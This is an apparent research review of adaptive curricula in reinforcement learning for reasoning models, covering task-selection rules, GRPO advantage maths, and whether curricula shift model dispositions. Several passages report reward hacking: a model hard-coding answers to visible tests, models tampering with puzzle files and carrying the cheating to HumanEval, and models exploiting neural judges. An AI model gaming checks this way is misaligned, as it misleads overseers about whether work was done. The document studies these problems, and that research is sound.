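# Whether adaptive curricula in reasoning RL shape a model's values and behaviour unintentionally

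## What a curriculum is and why it might change more than skill

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and programming. The model attempts a task several times, the program marks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. AI companies apply RLVR to models that have already learned to predict text. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers.

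A model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Trainers therefore need a rule, called a curriculum, for choosing which tasks the model sees, how often and in what order. Many now use an adaptive curriculum, which changes during training in response to the model's results, usually so that the model learns more from the same amount of computing.

A curriculum may change more than training efficiency. Training strengthens whatever the model did in its rewarded attempts, including habits that did not contribute to the success, and the curriculum determines which attempts there are to reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how trainers score model outputs, notes that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. That notion mostly excludes traits such as deference to the user or readiness to cut corners,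 so the reward does little to keep those traits stable while the rest of the model changes.

### One training step

Suppose the model is prompted with a competition problem whose answer is 204. It writes 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One sets up an equation and solves it, while another tries small cases and guesses the pattern. A short program, the checker, compares each rollout's final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

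A task's pass rate is the share of the model's rollouts that earn the reward. If four of sixteen rollouts earn it, the pass rate is about 25%. The pass rate depends on both the task and the model, so it changes as the model improves.

The most common method for updating the model from these rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each rollout's reward, which gives 0.75 for each correct rollout and -0.25 for each wrong one. It then divides this difference by the spread of rewards in the group to get the rollout's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all sixteen rollouts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to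 the step.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. A pointless digression in a correct solution is therefore reinforced as strongly as the decisive step.

A coding task works the same way, except that the checker runs the model's program against a set of tests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the company's influential reasoning model, describes 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The rewards depended only on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response. The company used simple rules instead of a neural network to judge responses because it had found that models learn to exploit neural judges in large training runs.

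### Four kinds of curriculum

In the oldest kind of curriculum, the trainer ranks the tasks before training, typically from easy to hard, and the model works through them in that fixed order. Such a curriculum is not adaptive, even if the ranking comes from the model's own pass rates at the start, because it doesn't change during training. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked 1,495 grade-school word problems through a GRPO run and found that many moved between easy, medium and hard as the model changed, sometimes in both directions. A ranking made at the start therefore becomes less accurate as training continues.

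A filter drops tasks. If trainers filter only once, before training, the curriculum is static and has the same weakness. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such estimates "grow stale as the policy shifts" (the policy is the model being trained). A filter that is rerun on fresh results during training is adaptive. After each pass through the data, one method in the survey by Wang and colleagues removes every problem on which all rollouts were correct. It keeps the problems on which all rollouts failed, since the improved model may solve some of them next time. Li and colleagues filtered by difficulty band, so that only tasks whose current pass rate fell inside a set range could affect the update.

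A sampler keeps the whole pool of tasks but changes the odds of drawing each one as training goes on. Two adaptive examples are AdaRFT, which is also in the survey, and Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe's *Goldilocks RL* (2026). AdaRFT sets a target difficulty and draws the tasks closest to it. It raises the target when the model's average reward climbs above a set level (about one half) and lowers it when the average falls below. *Goldilocks RL* uses a second network to predict how much the rewards will vary across rollouts on each question, and gives priority to questions with high predicted variation.

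Finally, a generator writes new tasks. In Absolute Zero, which Wang and colleagues also describe, one model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them. It gets no reward for proposing puzzles it always or never solves, and the most for proposing those it solves only occasionally. This reward makes the generator adaptive, but writing new tasks also changes the pool, so any side effect might come from the new tasks rather than from the choice among existing ones.

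### Reward hacking

All of these methods rely on the reward to show whether the model did the task, but sometimes the reward is misleading. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a flaw in the task or its checker, called a loophole, instead of doing what the designers intended. The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. It scored on average 20% more than human players.

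The coding version is simpler. A standard programming exercise asks for the number of ways to paint a grid of a given size in three colours so that no two neighbouring cells match. It includes three worked examples: a 1×1 grid has 3 ways, a 1×2 grid has 6 and a 5×5 grid has 580,986. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows a program that a model wrote for this exercise during training. The program returns the correct answers for those three sizes and 0 for every other grid. Training gave full reward to any program that passed the visible examples, so one that hard-coded the answers could score as well as a real solution. The prompt also asked for the most minimal code that would pass the examples, which made the shortcut easy to find.

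Researchers define a hack in slightly different ways. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as a hack when the tests pass but the underlying problem remains unsolved. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applies a similar rule to code, counting hard-coding the tests and any other way of passing them without solving the task. In one of their two environments, Deng and colleagues also count a rollout that supplies its own rigged tests even when its solution works, because it still attempts to cheat. Hacking rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

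Pass rates include rollouts that pass by cheating. A task on which half the rollouts pass this way and the rest fail has a 50% pass rate, the same as a task the model solves honestly half the time. A curriculum based only on pass rates treats the two tasks the same.

### Skill, strategy, shortcuts and dispositions

A curriculum might change four different things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running them together.

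Skill is what the model can do. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success rate on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Strategy is how the model approaches a task. The same model began to write much longer answers, check its own work and explore alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Nobody had shown it how to do any of this. The company had hoped that better ways of reasoning would emerge, so the change was not really an accident, but it shows that rewarding answers can also reshape the reasoning that leads to them.

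Shortcut use is the tendency to take a loophole when a task has one. It can rise while skill also appears to rise, because both increase reward.

A disposition is harder to define, so it helps to start with the weaker notion of a trait, which is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a scoring function that assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. The trait level is the average score over the model's responses, estimated on prompts not used in training. Some traits can be measured from the text alone, such as whether a model switches to a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Others must be measured from the model's internal activations. Either kind can drift during training even though it is not part of the reward.

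A trait becomes a disposition when it persists across situations unlike the training tasks. The hacking that Khalifa and colleagues studied partly meets this definition. Their models learned to cheat on an arithmetic puzzle by tampering with its files, and some then produced hard-coded answers on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The cheating spread beyond the original puzzle, but HumanEval is still programming with visible tests, so the result doesn't show how the same models would behave on a task such as summarising a contract.

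"Values" here means dispositions to behave in ways that carry over to unfamiliar situations. The term doesn't imply that a model has inner experience or holds principles as a person does. It also doesn't refer to what a model says its values are. Asking a model about itself turns out to be a poor way to learn how it behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than that model's own answers did.

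Evidence suggests that language models have stable dispositions, within limits. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas, set by prompt, and scored the conduct of all 25 pairs. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation and the underlying model for 21%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models' choices were predictable even in subject areas and framings absent from the data used to make the predictions, while weaker models' choices were much less predictable. This makes it harder to study how curricula affect dispositions, because most of the controlled experiments use small models, in which a disposition is probably hardest to detect.

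Behavioural tests also cannot fully establish why a model gives a particular answer. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper that draws on Aristotle, argues that the same compliant answer can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value or from a habit triggered by signs of evaluation. Accuracy scores are even less informative. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) observes that a single score does not distinguish between sound reasoning, memorised patterns and coincidence. Varied tests in unfamiliar settings can rule out some of these explanations, but not all.

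### The question, and what would answer it

If the reward function and the pool of tasks stay fixed, does the choice of which tasks to train on change behaviour that nobody meant to train?

Earlier experiments with video games make it plausible that a curriculum can change a model's goals as well as its skill. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When the coin was moved, the agents still dodged enemies competently and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. More varied coin positions in training made this error rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over just the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere.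 The reward was always for reaching the coin, and the choice of levels decided which goal the agent learned. A curriculum that favoured levels with the coin at the end could presumably have the same effect. But these were small game-playing agents, and the researchers changed which levels existed, which is a cruder intervention than selecting from a fixed pool.

For language models, the strongest evidence would be a controlled comparison between two groups of runs that start from the same model and use the same pool, reward and computing budget, but differ in the selection rule. Each group needs several runs because chance alone can shift the result considerably. For this reason, Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, and some of those recipes differed only in the order of the same prompts. The measurements should come from situations unlike the training tasks,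 because measurements from similar situations can establish a change in strategy or shortcut use but not in disposition.

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compared orderings of the same data, with the objective and budget held constant, and found that order alone could substantially change what a model learned. Adaptive curricula are difficult to test this way. The paper warns that a curriculum that adjusts itself during training mixes the effect of order with other effects of the training process. An adaptive rule also changes the mix of tasks and usually supplies more useful signal per step, so a model trained under it may behave differently simply because it has learned more. Comparing models at equal skill, as well as after equal numbers of steps, would partly address this problem.

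Experimenters could also run a replay, in which they record the sequence of tasks that an adaptive curriculum chose for one model and train a second model on the same sequence from the same starting point. If the second model drifted in the same way, the cause would be the tasks and their order. If only the first drifted, the cause would more likely be the continual adjustment to that model's own results. A null result would also need careful interpretation, because a few runs on a small model can rule out only large effects.

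## How curriculum methods in reinforcement learning choose tasks

The adaptive curricula now used to train language models come from methods for training much smaller agents, which controlled simulated robots, navigated mazes or played games. Researchers in that field use "teacher" for the algorithm that selects tasks and "student" for the agent being trained. A "level" is a single task, such as one maze, and an agent's success rate on a level corresponds to a language model's pass rate.

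*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) divides the subject into creating tasks, sequencing them and transferring what the agent learned on one task to the next. The rules below mostly concern sequencing. The survey explains that sequence can matter so much because an agent's experience on a task depends on how it already behaves, and so on the tasks it trained on earlier. For example, two agents that trained on different earlier tasks will make different attempts at the same maze.

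### Difficulty

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) formalised the easy-to-hard idea as a schedule of weights on training examples. The weights favour easy examples at first, then harder ones enter, and by the end every example has its full weight. No example's weight ever falls, a condition that many later methods dropped.

In their main demonstration, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full variety of shapes. Across 20 random starting points, test error was lowest when the easy phase took up half of the training time. Mixing both sets from the start gave worse results, so the extra examples alone don't explain the gain. Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that a curriculum affects both which solution the network reaches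 and how fast it gets there.

However, they had no general definition of "easy" and chose a measure to suit each experiment. Some of the benefit may come from cleaner data. In a separate test, a simple classifier had an error rate of 16.3% when trained without misleading examples and 17.1% when trained with them.

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines difficulty by the agent's own success rate. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a given point in a U-shaped maze and earned a reward only on arrival. After each round of training, the method measured how often the robot had reached each goal. Goals with a success rate between 10% and 90% counted as suitable, and a second network learned to generate more like them. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave much the same result.

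The robot learned faster this way than with goals drawn uniformly, many of which were out of its reach. But the method assumes that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy can reach it reliably. If that is false, the robot's success rate on a goal can stay at 50% forever. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) similarly object in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* that a middling success rate doesn't guarantee that the agent is improving.

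### Learning progress and prediction error

The alternative is to measure learning progress, which is the recent change in an agent's score on a task. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) introduced several teachers, algorithms that choose the agent's tasks, based on this measure. One of them stores the last few scores for each task, fits a straight line through them and favours the tasks with the steepest lines, whether rising or falling. The agent therefore also returns to tasks on which it is getting worse. The teacher occasionally picks a task at random so that it can detect when progress has become possible on a neglected one.

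They tested this on Minecraft mazes in five stages, from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the last stage made no progress, and one that trained on a uniform mix learned slowly. The learning-progress teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule. In one version of another test, in which a network learned to add long numbers, uniform sampling was competitive with the teacher, so the extra effort wasn't always justified.

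Portelas and colleagues extended the rule to tasks that vary continuously. Their two-legged robot walked along tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. For each new track, the teacher found the most similar earlier one and used the absolute difference between the two rewards as the measure of learning progress. It then drew more tracks from regions where this difference was large, but still chose 20% of tracks at random. After 20 million steps, the robot had mastered about 40% of the test tracks, compared with 18% when all training tracks were chosen at random. When the researchers raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 5, which added many impossible tracks, the share mastered fell only to 34%.

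Learning progress is hard to measure because it is a difference between noisy scores. Suppose the outcome of a task is a coin toss and the teacher compares single pass-or-fail attempts. The absolute difference will be 1 half the time, which looks like rapid progress. A teacher can avoid this by averaging several attempts before taking the absolute value.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses prediction error instead. Many game-playing agents include a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The teacher scores each level by the average size of the gap between predicted and actual reward. The reasoning is that predictions become accurate on levels the agent always solves or always fails, so the errors should be largest at the edge of its ability. An earlier method, *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), used similar errors to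 choose which stored experiences an agent should learn from again, whereas Prioritized Level Replay has the agent play the whole level again.

The teacher ranks levels by score. Under the main experiment's settings, score alone would make the top-ranked level about a thousand times as likely to be chosen as the second. The teacher assigns a tenth of the total probability according to how long ago the agent last played each level, because old scores were measured on an earlier version of the agent. Gains appeared only when the teacher used both scores and elapsed time. Across 16 video games, test scores averaged 28% above those from uniform sampling, with significant gains in ten. One of Matiisen's teachers averaged only 3% above uniform sampling in the same comparison and did significantly worse on one game.

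### Regret and learnability

Regret is the gap between the best return any policy could earn on a level and the return the current agent earns. An impossible level has zero regret, since no policy could do better than the current agent.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to correct a fault in earlier teachers that designed levels to minimise the agent's reward. Such a teacher can succeed by walling off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together:

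- The adversary lays out a maze.
- The protagonist, which is the agent that the researchers care about, attempts the maze several times.
- The antagonist, a second agent, attempts the same maze.

The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a large gap, and the protagonist for a small one. The adversary therefore earns nothing from a maze that neither agent can solve. If the agents also earn more reward for solving a maze quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

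PAIRED's protagonist solved a hand-designed labyrinth kept out of training in 40% of trials. An agent trained by a reward-minimising teacher solved it in 10% of trials, and one trained on random mazes solved it in none.

Calculating true regret requires the best possible policy, which nobody has for a complex task. Several later methods estimate regret without an antagonist, using the agent's own rewards and value predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. The first compares the highest return so far on a level with the value function's predictions. It did not correlate with how learnable a level was, and correlated slightly with success rate. The second averages the amounts by which rewards exceeded predictions. It was weakly related to learnability,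 but so noisy that it also favoured levels the robot had already solved. Much of the training therefore took place on mastered levels. The researchers suspect that the value predictions were poor because the robot saw so little of its surroundings.

Sampling for Learnability replaces regret estimates with the score p(1-p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The score, which the next section derives, is highest at a 50% success rate. By default, the teacher tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of each batch comes from those levels and half is random. In single-robot navigation, all the methods did about equally well on average, but Sampling for Learnability did better on each agent's worst levels. A teacher using nearly exact regret matched it, which suggests that the problem with the regret-based methods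 was inaccurate estimates rather than regret itself.

Researchers still pursue both approaches. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better regret estimate, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the learnability score.

### Five tasks compared

Suppose an agent has a pool of five mazes. One has a door that opens on half of all attempts, whatever the agent does. Another is long and can be solved, but the agent is far from finding the solution.

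| Maze | Success rate now | Recent change | Best possible rate | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 95% | 0 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two rooms | 70% | -20 points | 100% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Random door | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bridge | 30% | +15 points | 100% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Long maze | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The rules favour different mazes:

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
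|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | Corridor | Highest success rate, so it comes first |
| Intermediate difficulty | Two rooms, random door or bridge | All three lie between 10% and 90%, and the rule doesn't rank them |
| Learning progress, gains only | Bridge | Fastest improvement |
| Absolute learning progress | Two rooms | Largest change in either direction |
| Prioritized Level Replay | Random door | Largest expected prediction error, if the value function still predicts the earlier success rates |
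| True regret | Long maze | Furthest below the best possible rate |
| PAIRED | Bridge | Largest gap, if the antagonist sometimes solves every maze except the long one |
| Learnability | Random door | Success rate of exactly 50% |

Each maze is chosen by at least one rule, so "adaptive curriculum" covers several different pressures on training, and a side effect that appears under one rule may be absent under another. Success rates alone also don't show whether the agent is learning a maze, forgetting it, or has nothing to learn from it. The agent is forgetting the two rooms and learning the bridge, yet both have a learnability of 0.21. Two of the rules rank the random door first, although the agent can learn nothing from it.

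### Forgetting

An agent can lose a skill after the curriculum moves on to other tasks. As a baseline for their own teacher algorithms, Portelas and colleagues hand-designed a curriculum that moved from easy tracks to hard ones as the robot's reward rose. With the standard two-legged robot, this curriculum performed best for the first 10 million steps. Performance then fell quickly because the robot was training only on the hardest tracks and forgot the simpler ones.

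*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) reports that a Minecraft agent forgot tasks when its teacher chose tasks based only on improvements in the agent's scores. A teacher that also responded to falling scores largely prevented the forgetting, and its agent learned 82 tasks, compared with 43 under uniform sampling.

Another remedy is rehearsal. Florensa and colleagues drew a third of their training goals from earlier rounds, but stored goals can go out of date. The benchmark *TeachMyAgent* (2021) includes a test that wipes the student's learning partway through. Florensa's teacher kept proposing goals that were now too hard, while the learning-progress teacher from Portelas and colleagues adapted quickly.

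*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) argues that some forgetting is unavoidable in a simplified mathematical model of a curriculum. The proof assumes that each stage has its own ideal parameters and that training ends close to those of the last stage. Rehearsal, or continued practice on old tasks, would weaken the second assumption, which may be why it works.

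When a curriculum drops a task, training also stops reinforcing any habits that went with solving it. The curriculum could therefore erode those habits as well as skill, but these experiments measured only skill.

### Noisy and impossible tasks

As the random door illustrates, measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to randomness in the environment. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, warns of this weakness. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, where a 50% success rate reflects inconsistency in the agent rather than luck in the task. Separating inconsistency from luck remains a research problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes a new measure of learning progress and tests whether it can distinguish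 learnable structure from noise.

Impossible tasks cause problems for a teacher that scores tasks by failure rate instead of regret. The near-exact regret score in *No Regrets* was the failure rate, 1-p, which matches regret only if every level is solvable. Sealing the exit of the long maze in the table, for example, would reduce its true regret to zero but leave its failure rate at 100%. *No Regrets* restricted this teacher to solvable levels. Without the restriction, it performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable ones.

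True regret can mislead as well. Two mazes might look identical from the start but have the goal behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. Each maze has its own perfect policy, but no single agent can follow both. Some regret will remain however long the agent trains, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that this regret no longer indicates how much the agent can learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regret-maximising teacher can end up choosing only levels where regret can't fall any further. Learning then stalls, even if the agent could still improve on other levels.

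A curriculum can also misrepresent how common some features of an environment are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) considers environments with chance features, such as ice. If the teacher selects icy conditions far more often than they occur, the agent may learn a policy that suits ice and performs poorly where ice is rare. As in the CoinRun experiments, the choice of levels changes how the agent acts even though the reward stays the same.

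## Why tasks solved about half the time teach fastest

Adaptive curricula for language models mostly favour tasks the model sometimes solves. A short derivation shows why, and also gives the learnability score p(1-p), where p is the success rate, that Rutherford and colleagues used for robot navigation.

### From pass rate to update size

Suppose a task has pass rate p and each rollout earns a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward is then p. A success lies 1-p above this average and a failure lies p below it. Successes occur with probability p and failures with probability 1-p, so the variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is

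p(1-p)² + (1-p)p² = p(1-p).

The variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and zero when the model always or never succeeds.

The same expression appears in the training update. For every rollout, there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters that makes that rollout more probable. The simplest training methods move the model along this direction in proportion to the rollout's reward minus the average reward. Let S be the average direction for successful rollouts and F the average for failed ones. Successes occur with probability p and carry a weight of 1-p, so they contribute p(1-p)S. Failures occur with probability 1-p and carry a weight of -p, so they contribute -p(1-p)F. The expected update is the sum:

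p(1-p) × (S - F).

The update moves the model towards what distinguishes its successes from its failures, in proportion to p(1-p), where p is the pass rate. At a 99% pass rate, successes are common but each has almost no weight, while failures have a lot of weight but are rare. At 50%, both are common and have substantial weight.

### Mixed groups

In practice, the trainer doesn't know p and estimates the average from a group of G rollouts, which gives a signal only if its results are mixed. All G rollouts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1-p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

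1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.

For example, a task with a 5% pass rate has a 66% chance (0.95^8) of producing eight failures in a row, which leaves a 34% chance of a signal.

| Pass rate | Variance | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 83% | 97% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 81% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 34% | 56% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 8% | 15% |

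For groups of two, the formula reduces to 2p(1-p), which is twice the learnability score. In larger groups, the chance of a mixed group varies less across the middle range of pass rates. With eight rollouts, a task with a 30% pass rate gives a mixed group 94% of the time, so the need for mixed groups is a good reason to avoid very easy and very hard tasks but a weak reason to prefer 50% to 30%. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to set a range of pass rates. It requires at least 80% of groups to be mixed and chooses 20% to 80%, where at least 83.2% are mixed.

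Tasks near the extremes are common in real data. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many rollouts. About 11% of the problems had recorded pass rates of exactly 0 or 100%, and increasing the group size doesn't help at those rates.

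DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements. Every group in the update then provides a training signal, but generating the discarded rollouts still uses compute.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The derivation so far leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is the square root of their variance.

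In a group of eight with one success, the average reward is 0.125, so the success is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives advantages of 2.65 and -0.38. In a group with four successes, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are 1 and -1. The lone success therefore gets 2.65 times the weight of a success in the evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times without the division.

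But it is only one rollout. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to 5.3 in the group with one success and 8 in the evenly split group, so the task at intermediate difficulty still has more influence overall. Dividing p(1-p) by its own square root leaves √(p(1-p)), so the expected update for large groups becomes

√(p(1-p)) × (S - F).

Bay and Yearick prove an exact version for a group of any size, in which the standard deviation of the group's rewards replaces √(p(1-p)). The table uses both formulas to show the size of the expected update as a percentage of its size at a 50% pass rate, assuming S - F has the same length for every task.

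| Pass rate | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 44% | 25% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

With very large groups, the division more than doubles the relative influence of a task the model solves 5% of the time. With groups of eight, the effect is much smaller because two thirds of the groups for that task contain no successes, so there is nothing for the division to enlarge.

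The advantage of a rare success also can't exceed √(G-1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of 16. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct answers to hard tasks get too little credit on average in the groups that produce a signal, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. For example, at a 5% pass rate, a success is 0.95 above the model's average, but in a group of eight it is at most 0.875 above the group's average, because the success itself raises that average.

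Descriptions of the division can seem to contradict each other because it affects individual rollouts and whole tasks differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GRPO puts the most emphasis on tasks the model almost always solves or almost always fails. This is right about individual rollouts, since a rollout whose result differs from nearly all the others in its group gets the largest advantage. Mahrooghi and colleagues conclude from the same formula that tasks solved about half the time have the most influence, which is right about the task as a whole.

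*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives what training maximises with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, training maximises the average pass rate. With it, and with large groups, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is a task's pass rate. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1-p)), which is 2 at a 50% pass rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a task from 5% to 6% therefore counts for more than twice as much towards this objective as raising one from 50% to 51%. The task at 5% still gets the smaller update because its pass rate responds much less to a given change in the parameters.

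For the same reason, differences in learning speed are larger than differences in update size. In a simplified model of GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the change in pass rate p per step is proportional to p(1-p) raised to the power 3/2. By that formula, a task with a 5% pass rate improves only about 8% as fast as one at 50%.

### Variants without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the effect of the division a "question-level difficulty bias". Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the group average without the division, so a task's weight returns to p(1-p). RLOO, an older method, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Bay and Yearick show that this is equivalent to Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor.

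Dropping the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards matters most for rare successes. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it makes the advantage of a lone success about three times smaller in a group of eight attempts. In a group of 64, the advantage is about eight times smaller.

Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation of 6,000 tasks, each with a single adjustable parameter and a starting pass rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of tasks to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation contained no language model, and the tasks did not affect one another. Dr. GRPO's updates are also smaller at every pass rate, so if the learning rates were equal, some of its lag would reflect slower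 training overall.

It is unclear which weighting is better. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other objective to the plain pass rate, but they say the best choice depends on the context. Both objectives would produce the same result if a model could learn every task perfectly. Real runs end before that point, so the choice affects which tasks the model learns.

Dr. GRPO also removes the step in which GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this encourages models to write longer and longer wrong answers. If so, a detail of the update rule can create a habit that the reward does not encourage.

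### Signal and noise

The expected update is an average over all possible groups, but training samples only one group at a time. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore quantifies the reliability of a single update by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the expected update divided by the variance of the actual update. When the ratio is below 1, the noise is larger than the signal.

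They connect this ratio to learning with a standard result from optimisation. If g is the expected update, a step of fixed size improves the pass rate on average by at least

½ × |g|² × (1 - 1/SNR),

provided that the pass rate changes smoothly with the parameters. They then prove that with N rollouts, where N is at least 3, the ratio is at most 4Np(1-p) for pass rates below 25% or above 75%. With 24 rollouts, the number they use, this upper limit is 4.6 at a 5% pass rate and 0.95 at 1%. For the task at 1%, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

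More rollouts raise the limit, but the compute required grows at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that a hard task's value per unit of compute is limited by its pass rate. Their method tries each task four times, drops it if the results are all the same, and otherwise generates 20 more rollouts. A task with a 5% pass rate survives this screening about 19% of the time, compared with about 88% for a task with a 50% pass rate.

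The theorem puts an upper limit on the signal from tasks that are almost always or almost never solved. It doesn't cover the tasks in between, so it doesn't show that a 50% success rate is best, or even better than 30%. A low ratio also removes the guarantee of improvement, but doesn't prove that improvement will be small. In September 2025, the researchers warned of an issue in the preprint, so its claims need some caution. Readers can still check the limit, because it follows from the binomial distribution and doesn't depend on the experiments.

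Mahrooghi and colleagues instead base *Goldilocks RL* on the size of the expected update. They derive the formula √(p(1-p)) × (S - F) and show that, if each token's effect is limited, the update's length is at most a constant times √(p(1-p)). This limit is highest at 50%, but the actual update also depends on S - F, which varies between tasks, so two tasks solved half the time can produce updates of very different sizes. The researchers describe their analysis as a simplified intuition rather than a full theory.

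They also point out that an average reward near 50% across a whole batch is not evidence of a good curriculum. A batch in which the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average but gives no signal, so their selector scores each task separately.

Other derivations reach similar formulas from different assumptions. *Prompt replay* (2026) shows that, without the division, the improvement from one small step has an upper limit proportional to p(1-p). Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, consider training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. They give p(1-p)/(2β²) as a lower limit on the distance between the starting model and the best model under that penalty.

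That limit is an approximation for strong penalties. At p = 0.9 and β = 1, the exact formula in their paper gives a distance of 0.035, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.045. The exact distance peaks near a 50% success rate only when β is large; it peaks at 42% when β is 1 and at 10% when β is 0.1. By this measure, a weakly penalised model has most to learn from tasks it usually fails, and Liu, Chen and colleagues train with no penalty.

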